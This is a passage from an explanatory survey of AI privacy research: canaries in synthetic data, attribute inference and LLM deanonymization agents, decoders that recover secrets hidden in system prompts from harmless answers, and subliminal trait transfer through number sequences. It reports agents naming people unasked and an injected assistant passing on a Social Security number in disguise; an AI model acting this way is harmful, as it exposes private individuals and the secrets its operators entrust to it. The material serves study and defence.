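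Most of their canaries were fake business emails written by a model. They could make the emails stranger by raising the model's temperature, which makes it choose less likely words more often. The table shows the share of planted canaries that each method caught at a 1% false-positive rate, so random guessing would score 1%.

| Canary | Copies planted | Word-pair test | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
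| Fake email, strange wording | 10 | 1.5% | 32.7% |
| Fake email, normal wording | 10 | 1.2% | 17.2% |
| Real Enron email | 10 | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| Random tokens | 10 | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Fake email, strange wording | 3 | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| Fake email, normal wording | 3 | 1.1% | 2.8% |

The second model did far better with ten copies of each canary, but only slightly better than guessing with three. It would therefore probably miss a memo that appeared once in the Leeds manufacturer's email archive. Random tokens were again the hardest to detect, even with ten copies.

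The table probably overstates the improvement on Meeus and colleagues' method, because Mitchell and colleagues ran the word-pair test without comparison datasets, which had helped it catch 10.4% of the planted canaries in the movie reviews. They argue this is more realistic because an attacker usually sees only one synthetic dataset, and they expect comparison datasets would improve both methods.

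The paper's pseudocode includes the planted canaries in the second model's training data, which would make the test circular, but its main text describes training on synthetic emails only. The main text is probably right, because training directly on the canaries should have made them much easier to detect when there were three copies of each.

The second model could sometimes recover a canary's content too. Mitchell and colleagues prompted it with the first 50 tokens of each canary. It produced the next ten tokens, exactly or with a few changes, more often for planted canaries than for those that weren't planted. Synthetic data can therefore reveal some of a record's content, as well as evidence that the record was used.

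### Secrets about a whole dataset

Some secrets are facts about a collection of records and don't depend on any one of them. Suppose 8% of the manufacturer's emails in January discuss redundancies in Leeds. Good synthetic emails should resemble the real ones, so about 8% of them may discuss redundancies too. A contractor who read 1,000 synthetic emails could estimate the share with a standard error of less than one percentage point. The contractor would then have good reason to suspect the plant was in trouble, without identifying any real email.

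Researchers call this property inference. Ateniese, Mancini and colleagues (2015) demonstrated an early version in *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*. They trained many models on datasets with and without a chosen property, then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart by the models' parameters. The classifier could detect, for example, whether a speech recognizer had been trained on speakers of Indian English.

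In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Pengrun Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) extended this to language models fine-tuned on conversations between patients and doctors. They tried to infer properties such as patients' demographics and how common certain illnesses were. In one attack, they had the model generate many conversations and counted how many had the property. In another, they trained comparison models on datasets where they knew the true share of conversations with the property, and learned how word frequencies in the models' output changed with that share. The attacks succeeded against several models.

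Membership tests are little use here, because removing any one email would barely change the 8%. Differential privacy doesn't solve the problem either, since it hides each record's contribution while letting an organization publish fairly accurate totals, and the secret here is a total. Urania could stay within its privacy guarantee and still report that many employees were asking about redundancy pay, if the right keywords were on its list. The manufacturer would have to decide which totals were confidential, withhold them from its reports, and change the mix of emails used to produce the synthetic ones.

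## Can a model infer a secret that no one wrote down?

Someone posts this (invented) comment on an anonymous forum:

> Took the grandkids to the Hoppings again, same as every June. I told them my year was the last to sit O-levels and they asked what an O-level was.

The Hoppings is a funfair in Newcastle upon Tyne, so the writer probably lives in or near that city. English schools replaced O-levels with a new exam after the summer of 1987. Pupils usually sat O-levels at 16, so the writer is probably 55 or 56 in December 2026.

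Researchers call this attribute inference. An exact-match tripwire can't catch it because neither "Newcastle" nor "55" appears in the comment. A sentinel beside the comment wouldn't help either, since someone can work out where the writer lives without copying the comment. The forum's owner couldn't list the words to watch for without already knowing the writer's city and age.

### Profiles from ordinary comments

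*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero et al., 2023) showed that language models could make such inferences cheaply and on a large scale. In one example, a commuter complains about getting stuck waiting for "a hook turn". GPT-4 placed the commuter in Melbourne, which is known for that unusual traffic maneuver.

The researchers collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and spent about 112 hours reading them and labeling what they could tell about each user's age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They then asked nine models to infer the same attributes and scored the answers against the 1,066 labels the human readers were reasonably sure of.

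GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It got 86.2% of locations right but only 62.5% of incomes. The researchers estimated that the models did the work at a hundredth of the cost and 240 times the speed of human readers.

Nobody asked the Reddit users whether the labels were true, so these figures measure agreement with careful human readers. If a model and a reader made the same wrong guess because they relied on the same stereotype, that guess would count as a success.

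Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through a commercial tool that replaced names, places, organizations, dates and numbers with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% to 55%, which is still high for text with the place names removed. Its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% on the attributes that human readers had found easiest to infer, but only from 69.2% to 61.5% on the hardest, of which there were few. The tool worked best on facts that people had stated outright. In the comment above, it might remove "the Hoppings" but leave "O-levels".

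### From attributes to names

GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, and recent studies have tried to identify the person who wrote a text. A few attributes can be enough to identify someone. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that ZIP code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of people in the United States.

Researchers tested an AI agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model summarized each user's posts and removed names, links and usernames. The agent then searched the web for each person. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for nearly all the rest. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

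In a larger test, researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. For each profile, a program compared summaries by meaning and picked the 100 most similar accounts. One model then chose the most likely account, and a stronger model gave the match a confidence rating. When the researchers set the confidence threshold so that 99% of the proposed matches were correct, this method found 45.1% of the people. Comparing summaries by meaning alone found 4.4%, and an older method designed for film ratings found 0.1%.

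Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link to their LinkedIn pages are probably easier to identify than people who are trying to hide. Everyone they looked for also had an account in the pool, and more of the matches would be wrong if many people did not. People who post more are also much easier to match. In a separate test, the researchers split Reddit users' posts about films into two profiles and tried to match them. At a threshold where 90% of matches were correct, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both profiles and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

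An agent may also identify someone without being asked. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents an anonymized source and a second source with overlapping clues. Even when the instructions described an ordinary analysis, Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases. A manager who asked an agent to summarize an anonymous staff survey could therefore receive a name by accident.

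Ko and colleagues also re-created two well-known privacy failures. They chose 40 search histories from logs that AOL released in 2006, favoring histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. An agent with web access produced 10 identities that the researchers could confirm. They then gave agents a few film ratings, with errors added, and asked which of 1,000 anonymous Netflix users had made them. With two ratings, GPT-5 was right 79.2% of the time, Claude 4.5 53.3%, and the traditional method 56% to 60%. With eight ratings, every method was at least 97% accurate. The main change may be that an attacker no longer needs to design a matching program for each dataset.

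### Hiding the name

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested how well common defenses work against such agents. They had a model write 822 interview transcripts using public facts about real people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit. They knew whom each transcript described, so they could count correct identifications. The five best of 15 model setups each identified 47% to 48% of the people. Three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training.

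Most people are probably harder to identify, because few have as much about themselves online as someone who invites questions from strangers. Wen and Li also examined 1,250 real anonymized interviews that Anthropic had released, and verified matches for only 43 (3.4%). There was no answer key, so the true number of correct matches could be higher.

The researchers tried the defenses on 143 of the synthetic transcripts. The table shows how often an average model setup identified the person.

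| Defense | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Mask names, places and similar details | 62.0% |
| Mask them and paraphrase the text | 45.9% |
| Remove passages that a trained model marks as identifying | 35.1% |
| Replace identifying details with false ones | 34.2% |
| Tell the attacking model to protect privacy | 21.6% |

The top figure is high because at least one setup had already identified the person in each of these transcripts. After masking, at least one setup still identified the person in 85.3% of them. False details worked better than masking, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person.

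The privacy instruction has the best score in the table, but the score counts only names. Of the replies that withheld the name, 58% still described the person in some detail. One described a research fellow in biochemical engineering and named two institutions where the person worked, which could be enough for a reader to find that person. In 37% of the replies without a name, the model had come across the name while searching. A tripwire that searched the replies for the person's name would have missed both the descriptions and the searches that turned up the name.

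### Linking records by meaning

Hospitals and companies often remove names and other identifiers from records before sharing them. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) measured what such records reveal to someone who already knows a little about a person in them.

The researchers split each original record into separate facts, chose three at random and paraphrased them to represent what an attacker might have heard from a friend or read on social media. For each fact, a program found the closest match in meaning among the shared records, then picked the record with the most matches. A language model compared that record with the original, fact by fact, to measure how much of the original the attacker had recovered.

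One set of records were patient descriptions from medical exam questions. After Microsoft's Azure tool removed the identifiers, the program still picked the right record 79% of the time, and the attacker could recover 74% of the original information. The attacker could recover only 20% from the three facts alone, so most of what the attacker recovered came from the shared records. For a set of chatbot conversations, the attacker could also recover 74%, compared with 35% from the three facts alone.

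Despite the 74% result, the tool is right to leave symptoms in medical records, because the records would be useless to researchers without them. But as with Clio's summaries, a few symptoms can also identify someone. Brown, Lee and colleagues had already argued in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) that no general rule can specify which words to delete, because whether a detail is private depends on its context.

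Xin and colleagues say that word-matching scores make such records look safer than they are. On a scale where 100% means that nothing leaks, the Azure records scored 73% by word overlap but only 26% by meaning. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because even the unedited records scored 71% by word overlap, apparently because that method often led the attacker to the wrong record. When the researchers used a better keyword search to find the record, the word-overlap score for the Azure records fell to 34%, close to the score by meaning. The gap remained wide for records that a model had sanitized and paraphrased, which scored 66% by words and 33% by meaning. Word matching can therefore work fairly well on text with parts blacked out, but much less well on rewritten text.

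Synthetic records with differential privacy protected patients much better, leaving 10% or less of the information recoverable. But they were nearly useless, since a model answered 42% of the exam questions correctly with these records and 44% with no patient description.

### A fact deleted from the training data

A model can infer facts that none of its training documents state. In a simple example from Hartmann and colleagues, one document names a student's supervisor, another says where the supervisor teaches, and the model works out where the student studies.

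In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could combine thousands of much weaker clues. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about places with code names, such as "City 50337". Each statement gave the approximate distance or direction between one of these places and a real city at least 2,000 kilometers away. A single distance puts the place on a large circle around the known city. Circles around several cities cross at one point, which for City 50337 was Paris.

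The fine-tuned model could identify City 50337 as Paris, name its country and answer questions about its food, without writing out any reasoning. No training example had named Paris as the answer or asked the model to identify the place. In other tasks, models trained on individual coin flips could report whether the coin was biased, and models trained on input-output pairs could describe the function that connected them.

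The researchers needed to rule out lucky guesses, since a model that often answers "Paris" will sometimes be right. For most questions, they checked how often the model gave the same answer when they asked about a different code name. The models beat this kind of baseline on all five tasks.

This is a problem for anyone who tries to keep a secret out of a model by deleting the documents that state it. The Leeds manufacturer could remove every email that mentions the closure and still leave emails that cancel the canteen's deliveries, end a lease and move machines to another site. A model trained on the remaining emails might infer the closure, and a search of the training data for "closure" or K7Q2-XV9M-41TD would find nothing.

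But the experiment was much easier than that. The model had about 5,000 statements about each hidden city, in a similar form, and had already learned a great deal about Paris. One plant closure would probably leave far fewer clues, mixed in with unrelated emails. Treutlein and colleagues also found that the ability was unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn complicated patterns. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks where they compared them, so today's models may well be better. They also repeated one task successfully on Llama 3, an open model.

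### A leak or a good guess?

The main objection to research on attribute inference is that a correct inference may not come from a leak. Suppose that 700 of a forum's 1,000 members are over 50. A program that answers "over 50" for everyone is right 70% of the time without reading any comments. If a language model reads the members' comments and is right 72% of the time, it gets only 20 more people right. A model whose true accuracy was 70% would score at least 72% by chance about one time in eleven.

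Accuracy also hides how the model got its score. Here are two ways to be right about 720 of the 1,000 people.

| | Says "over 50" for people over 50 | Says "over 50" for everyone else | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that nearly always says "over 50" | 680 of 700 | 260 of 300 | 0.10 |
| Model that is equally accurate on both groups | 504 of 700 | 84 of 300 | 0.44 |

Both models are 72% accurate, but the one in the bottom row has learned much more from the comments. A study should therefore report the true-positive and false-positive rates, or at least compare accuracy with the share of people with the most common answer.

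Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, applied the objection to attacks that use a model to fill in the missing part of a record from its training data. Statisticians have long filled such gaps without the model by imputation, which uses patterns in similar records.

The researchers trained models on hospital and census records, then tried to infer attributes such as patients' ethnicity. About 28% of the hospital patients were Hispanic, so someone who always answered "not Hispanic" would be right 72% of the time. The best attack with access only to the model's outputs also used imputation, and it was right 74% of the time. In most of the tests, three other published or adapted attacks did worse than always giving the most common answer.

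Jayaraman and Evans then considered attackers who only want to find people with a particular trait. Each attacker picked the 100 patients who seemed most likely to be Hispanic. The table shows how many of those 100 were actually Hispanic, depending on how many similar records the attacker could learn from.

| Method | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, without the model | 62 | 39 | 24 |
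| Using the model's outputs | 60 | 42 | 33 |
| Using the model's internal activity | 64 | 51 | 50 |

Picking patients at random would find about 28. An attacker who has 5,000 similar records gains almost nothing from the model. With only 50, imputation does no better than chance, but an attacker who can see inside the model gets half of the picks right. What the model reveals in that case is mostly about the population rather than any one patient. Jayaraman and Evans found that the risk was the same for people whose records were not in the training data.

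As with the share of emails about redundancies, neither removing one record nor using differential privacy would do much to prevent this. Jayaraman and Evans still count it as a privacy risk, because a model that reveals patterns in a population can help someone guess a sensitive fact about a person in it. That seems right, but the hospital would have to address the risk by limiting access to the model.

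The right baseline depends on the claim. If researchers claim that a text gives away its author's age, they should compare the model's guesses with those of someone who has the same background information but hasn't seen the text. If they claim that a model leaked a particular record, they should compare it with a model trained without that record, as described earlier.

By this standard, the studies above vary in strength. Xin and colleagues measured what the attacker's own facts revealed, and the gap between 20% and 74% is too wide for guesswork to explain. GPT-4's 86.2% on location in the Reddit study is also hard to attribute to general statistics, because there are so many possible places. Its 97.8% on sex is weaker evidence, because there are only two likely answers and one may have been far more common. The objection applies least to the studies that identify people by name, since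 no general statistic can pick one account out of 89,000. In those studies, the model may instead have learned about the person in training, which is why Wen and Li's tests without web search are useful.

### Is copying overrated?

Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* that their field pays too much attention to copying. They call word-for-word repetition of pretraining data "overrated" as a threat, especially for text that a model saw fewer than four times. They worry more about models that infer private facts, agents that pass on what they read and search tools that gather scattered details. In one of their examples, ChatGPT found the name of someone's pet cat in a hidden comment in a web page's code. Many websites ask about pets when people reset their passwords.

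They support the argument with a survey of 1,322 papers on AI privacy from eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. A language model sorted the papers by the kind of harm they addressed.

| Kind of harm | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Leaks of training data | 48.4% |
| Exposure of users' conversations by the provider | 43.6% |
| Inference of personal attributes | 5.8% |
| Leaks from prompts, retrieved documents and agents | 2.0% |
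| Gathering of scattered public facts | 0.2% |

The 48.4% covers research on copying, but also on membership inference, attribute inference attacks on trained models, differential privacy, deleting data from models and stealing the models themselves. Many of these papers address leaks that an exact-match search would miss. The survey also covers years when language models were much weaker, so a low share for inference over the whole decade is not surprising. But the survey does show that researchers at these conferences had done little work on agents and search tools by 2025.

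The best case for continuing to measure copying starts with fine-tuning, where a model sees a small dataset many times. Mireshghallah and Li accept that memorization is a real risk there, and cite a study in which fine-tuning raised memorization rates from at most 5% to between 60% and 75%. Companies that train models on confidential data usually do so by fine-tuning, so the risk is greatest for the people most likely to plant a sentinel.

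Copying is also much clearer evidence than inference. Imputation might explain a correct prediction that the Leeds plant will close, but not an answer that contains K7Q2-XV9M-41TD.

An exact search is close to the right test for passwords and access keys, such as the AWS keys that Dragos planted, because they are dangerous only when copied exactly. Mireshghallah and Li note that a public web archive from December 2024, of a kind that developers use for training, contained about 12,000 working passwords and access keys.

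## Can an answer that never mentions a secret still reveal it?

Suppose the Leeds manufacturer puts the closure memo in its assistant's prompt and tells the assistant not to mention it. An outsider asks for a short story, and the assistant writes about a woman working her last shift at a mill. The story doesn't repeat or paraphrase anything in the memo. But if the assistant would have chosen another subject without the memo, its choice is a clue to the memo's contents.

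Researchers tested for this kind of influence in 2026 and found it in most of the models. The evidence is strong for single words and short numbers but much weaker for secrets like a plant closure.

### Secret words in stories

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven models from six companies a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a story of five to eight paragraphs. They used 15 secret words, including objects such as "violin", ideas such as "patience" and duller words such as "invoice".

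No story contained its secret word, so a program searching for the word would have missed them all. But when the word was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 described an old stringed instrument and its bow. When it was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who climbs a spiral staircase every evening to polish a great lens.

To detect subtler traces, Holtzman and West showed a model two stories it had written with different secrets and asked which one went with a given word. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows how often the model chose correctly under two different instructions for writing the stories.

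| Writer | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid anything associated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

In the middle column, the reader did clearly better than guessing on five of the seven models. In another test, it saw one story instead of two and had 20 guesses at the word. It named the exact word in 45 of 210 trials, including 14 of 30 for Opus.

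Holtzman and West also had Opus and DeepSeek read the other models' stories, because a model might recognize its own habits more easily than an outsider would. Opus matched DeepSeek's stories to their words 86.7% of the time, more often than DeepSeek did. So the clues are in the text, and a stronger reader can find more of them.

Each model's score comes from 420 comparisons, but these reuse the same 15 stories in every possible pairing. One unusually revealing story therefore affects many comparisons, which makes the score less reliable than 420 independent comparisons would be. The best reason to trust the result is that it held up with new words. With 15 nouns picked at random from a list of common ones, the reader scored between 60% and 70% on Llama, Opus, DeepSeek and Sonnet.

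Holtzman and West conclude that all seven models leak. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, this conclusion depends on counting scores below 50% as leaks too. A reader who is reliably wrong still has information, because anyone who knows this can reverse the answers. GPT-5.4 also scored below 50% on two other word lists, so chance is a less likely explanation. But Opus and DeepSeek did no better than guessing on GPT-5.4's stories, so an outsider would have had trouble using any clues in the stories.

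### Avoidance as a clue

When Holtzman and West gave a stricter order, to avoid any theme, image or word associated with the secret, six of the seven models scored far below 50% (right-hand column of the table). A model avoiding "violin" writes less about music than one avoiding "cactus", so a reader looking for violins picks the wrong story.

Under the stricter instruction, reversing the reader's answers raises its accuracy for Opus from 25% to 75%, almost as high as under the milder instruction. For GPT-5.4, which had seemed to keep secrets best, reversing them raises accuracy from 8.8% to 91.2%, the highest figure for any model under either instruction.

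Opus, told to avoid "patience", wrote about a man who smashes a plate, drives off at over ninety miles an hour and destroys a desk. Under the strict order, Sonnet set at least ten of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, including those where the secret was "violin", "copper" or "entropy". When the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. Someone who had read several of Sonnet's stories could have guessed the secret because the lighthouse was missing.

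Avoidance still helps against someone with no idea what the secret is. Under the strict order, the reader named the exact word in only 2 of 210 trials, compared with 45 before. A journalist might learn something from what the assistant avoided if they already suspected that either Leeds or another plant would close, but probably not if they had no suspicions.

The reader also has to know that the writer is avoiding something. When Holtzman and West told the reader to look for conspicuous absences, its score rose to 59.5% for Opus and 69.8% for Grok, but it still did no better than guessing for the other four models they tested this way.

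### Short jokes, small models and decoys

Short jokes revealed nothing. The reader scored between 46% and 55%, because several models told the same stock joke whatever the secret was. Opus wrote that scientists don't trust atoms "because they make up everything" for 11 of the 15 secret words. For the other four, it told a library joke that it also told when it had no secret.

Length alone doesn't explain the difference. Jokes with a setup of several paragraphs did leak for some models, with scores of 72% for Sonnet and 70% for DeepSeek. But five-paragraph essays were nearly as long as the stories, and only Llama's leaked clearly, apparently through its choice of topic. One essay it wrote with the secret word "violin" was about live music. Tasks seem to reveal the most when they leave the model many decisions about setting, character and plot.

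Larger models leaked more. Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, but the 70-billion version scored 84%. Google's Gemma 3 models scored 59% at 4 billion parameters and 83% to 84% at 12 billion and 27 billion. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models attend more closely to the prompt throughout a long text and write more varied stories, so the secret can influence more choices. Newer models have since replaced most of the ones they tested, but the problem may not have shrunk.

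The researchers also tried a decoy, telling the model to think about a second word instead of the secret. With Llama, the reader's score for the real secret fell from 79% to 51%, and the reader detected the decoy 71% of the time. The decoy reduced leakage by 16 to 19 points for DeepSeek and Opus but had little effect for Sonnet.

When the reader had to name a word unaided, it found the real secret in 12 of 75 decoy trials and the decoy in 9, but never both in the same trial. Holtzman and West take this as a sign that a model writes toward one idea at a time, but the numbers are too small to establish that. If finding the secret and finding the decoy were unrelated, both would happen in only one or two trials on average, and in none about one time in five.

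All these secrets were single words in very short prompts, which left the model little else to write about. Holtzman and West note that a longer prompt might hide the secret among other influences. The Leeds memo would probably have less effect on a story if it were one of 50 documents in the assistant's context.

### Secret numbers and harmless answers

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, tested a more exact kind of secret, a random number. They put it in the system prompts of eight commercial models, with an order never to reveal it. They first asked for the number directly, with requests such as "What is your secret code?", and the models refused all 160 times.

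They then asked for harmless things, such as a list of random numbers, a recipe or a trivia quiz. For each model, they collected answers written with about 1,000 known secrets and trained a decoder, a small language model that predicts the secret from the answer. The decoder's only input was the text that any customer would see. They tested it on answers they had held back from training.

The decoders recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, the best decoder for Opus recovered the whole number in 82% of trials, compared with a one in 10,000 chance for a random guess. That decoder needed a series of requests, each based on the digits it had already worked out. With a fixed set of requests, the success rate for Opus was 44%. With eight digits, the best result was on Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the decoder recovered 41% of individual digits, compared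 with 10% for guessing.

The perfect score on two-digit numbers is less impressive than it looks. There are only 100 possible numbers, and the decoder had seen every test number in training, so it only had to recognize the kind of answer that went with each one. The result is still realistic, because an attacker could train a decoder the same way. In the 82% experiment, the researchers kept the test numbers out of the training data, so that decoder must have learned a more general pattern.

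As a check, the researchers trained identical decoders on the same answers with the secrets shuffled. Those decoders did almost no better than guessing, so a flaw in the method does not explain the original decoders' success. *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks*, from a separate team, similarly reports that harmless answers contained statistical signals about hidden context even when models never revealed a secret verbatim.

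### The number that never comes up

Fairoze and colleagues think the main cause is what they call suppression, in which a model told to protect a number avoids writing it, even where it would have appeared by chance.

Suppose the secret is 42 and the model writes 1,000 random two-digit numbers, choosing evenly among the other 99 possibilities. The chance that any particular one of those never appears is

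(98/99)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004.

The other 99 numbers have therefore almost certainly appeared, and only 42 is missing. A program searching the output for 42 would report no leak, even though the absence of 42 reveals the secret. Real models favor some numbers over others, so a decoder has to learn how often each model produces each number before it can spot a suspicious gap.

The researchers measure the effect for a secret of *N* digits as

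suppression = 1 − (how often the model writes the secret) / 10⁻ᴺ.

A score of 0 means the secret appears as often as chance predicts, and 1 means it never appears. Opus scored 0.63 on two-digit secrets, so it wrote the protected number about 0.37% of the time instead of the 1% expected by chance.

The best evidence for suppression comes from prompts where the model had to protect only one of several numbers. The decoders recovered the protected number far more often than chance from four of the six models tested, but never did meaningfully better than chance on the unprotected numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the unprotected numbers in its answers and never the protected one. If the decoders were picking up any number in the prompt, they should have found the unprotected ones too.

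The wording of the instruction also mattered. The table shows the share of digits a decoder recovered from two-digit secrets under three of the five instructions tested. Guessing would recover 10%.

| Model | Long, formal secrecy policy | Standard order | "Keep it private" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 43% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 42% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 70% | 69% |

For Opus and GPT-5.4, stronger instructions made the secret easier to recover. Each figure is based on only ten secrets, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the drop for Opus is large. A company can't safely respond by weakening its instructions, because an assistant given casual instructions may be more willing to give the number to someone who asks.

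Across the eight models, those that suppressed more tended to leak more, with a rank correlation of 0.95 (1 means the two rankings match exactly). Most of that correlation comes from the gap between models that leaked and models that barely did. The order among the leaky models is unclear, and Opus leaked more than GPT-5.4 despite suppressing slightly less.

A decoder identified the first digit of Gemini 3.1 Pro's eight-digit secrets every time. The model was presumably avoiding not only the secret but also numbers that resembled it, such as those with the same first digit. Avoiding the exact number alone can't explain the result, because a model would almost never write a particular eight-digit number by chance, so its absence wouldn't be noticeable.

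In another test, the researchers hid a single digit, gave the models 178 requests from real chatbot users, and deleted every digit from the answers. A decoder that used only the meaning of the remaining text still identified Opus's secret digit 61% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the best decoder used the length of the answers and was right 41% of the time. Blocking digits in the output would not have been enough to protect this secret. With only ten possible secrets, though, a decoder could learn how each prompt happened to affect the model's style, whether or not the model was avoiding anything.

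### What the attacker has to know

The conditions in these experiments favored the attacker. The decoder produces a fixed number of digits, so the attacker must know how long the secret is. The attacker must also know which model the company uses and pay to study it. At August 2026 prices, the queries for the four-digit attack on Opus cost about $5,000, but the attacker could reuse the trained decoder against other users of the same model.

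The leak also depends on the company's instructions naming the protected value. A general request to be discreet gives the model no particular number to avoid, so the researchers say the decoder has nothing to recover. Making the number less prominent can also reduce the leak. When the researchers put a two-digit secret on one line of a user's memory file, surrounded by other numbers, exact recovery fell from 38% to 3% for Opus and from 49% to 1% for GPT-5.4, but stayed at about 60% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

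The main results are also best cases, because the researchers tried 18 kinds of request and several decoders for each model and secret length, then reported the combination that worked best. Requests for lists of numbers revealed the most, while open-ended writing revealed almost nothing about two-digit secrets. Choosing the best of many results inflates weak ones. If 50 decoders each guessed the first digit of 100 secrets at random, the luckiest would typically be right about 17% of the time. Luck could explain the 19% reported for GPT-5.4 nano on eight-digit secrets, but not the 82% for Opus.

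Fairoze and colleagues describe GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast as resistant because the paper's decoders never beat chance on either model at four digits or more. The claim is stronger for GPT-5.4 nano, because the paper also reports that decoders got the first of eight digits right more than 30% of the time on the other seven models, including Grok 4.1 Fast.

The reference on the Leeds memo is probably safe from this kind of attack, because K7Q2-XV9M-41TD would not turn up by chance and an outsider wouldn't know its format. The 412 job losses are more exposed, because a model told to protect that number might avoid it when an outsider asks for invented figures for a fictional company. Nobody has shown that a decoder could recover a fact like the closure, and the researchers leave the study of secrets in free text to future work.

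Fairoze and colleagues also found that an attacker who can slip instructions to an AI personal assistant can often make it pass on a Social Security number in disguised form.

### Memories behind an ordinary email

Many assistants store facts about their users and put them in the prompt for later conversations. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models use such memories appropriately. It gives models invented users with more than 100 personal attributes each and a range of tasks, such as writing a message to someone on the user's behalf. An attribute may be essential for one task but inappropriate to share in another. Some leading models disclosed up to 69% of attributes inappropriately.

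Fairoze and colleagues used one of these invented users to look for ways that memories influence answers without being visible in the text. They put a random selection of the user's 15 memories in Claude Opus 4.6's prompt and had the model carry out routine tasks. A decoder then predicted from each answer whether a given memory had been in the prompt. They compared the decoder with an LLM judge, a language model asked to decide whether the answer disclosed the memory.

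The decoder's advantage was 0.319, and the judge's was 0.058. The table shows what their error rates would mean for 1,000 answers written with a memory in the prompt and 1,000 written without it.

| Detector | Flagged with the memory | Flagged without it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 82 | 24 | 0.058 |
| Decoder, normal threshold | 638 | 319 | 0.319 |
| Decoder, as strict as the judge | 140 | 24 | 0.116 |

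At its normal threshold, the decoder finds far more cases than the judge but also flags nearly a third of the answers that the memory couldn't have influenced. The bottom row is the fairest comparison because it sets the decoder to the judge's false-positive rate of 2.4%. At that rate, the decoder found 1.7 times as many cases as the judge (a true-positive rate of 0.140 versus 0.082) but missed 86% of all cases.

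In one example, the model emailed a performance review committee to explain changes in the user's productivity. The email mentioned four days of leave to attend court, and both detectors recognized that memory. The prompt also included a memory that the user had read two books on adoption. The email didn't mention the books, but the decoder correctly predicted that this memory was in the prompt. One correct prediction proves little when the decoder raises so many false alarms, so the rates over many answers are better evidence.

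The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the judge, because the researchers asked it to look for explicit repetition, while the decoder had trained on Opus's answers about the same user and the same 15 memories. To use such a decoder, an outsider would need to know which facts the assistant might be storing. A developer testing its own assistant already has that list, so the method may be more useful for audits than for attacks.

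### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Harmless-looking output can also affect other models that train on it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves owls, and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers, then fine-tune a second copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining answers. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it often names owls.

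The training data contains no words, so an exact-match search or an LLM judge has nothing to find. The effect can still be very large. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports an experiment in which a student trained on numbers from a cat-loving teacher chose cats in 91.1% of its responses. The rate was 2.9% for a student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher and 3.1% for the original model, so training on numbers was not enough by itself to cause the preference.

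Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. The student learns to imitate those numbers by acquiring a similar shift, which also makes it favor cats when the subject is animals. When the researchers undid the student's shift along that direction, more than half of the trait disappeared.

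This would also explain why the effect works best when teacher and student start as the same model, since a direction that affects both cats and numbers in one model may not affect both in another. The researchers found that shifting a model's activity helped it predict numbers from a copy of itself with the same trait, but did not reliably help it predict numbers from a different model.

Even between identical models, the transfer is unreliable. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports a meaningful effect in only one of four models when the teacher's preference came from a prompt. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the transfer depended heavily on context. One student, trained with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT, named wolves 97.9% of the time when tested with that prompt and 13.0% of the time with an empty one. The untrained model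 named them 8.9% of the time.

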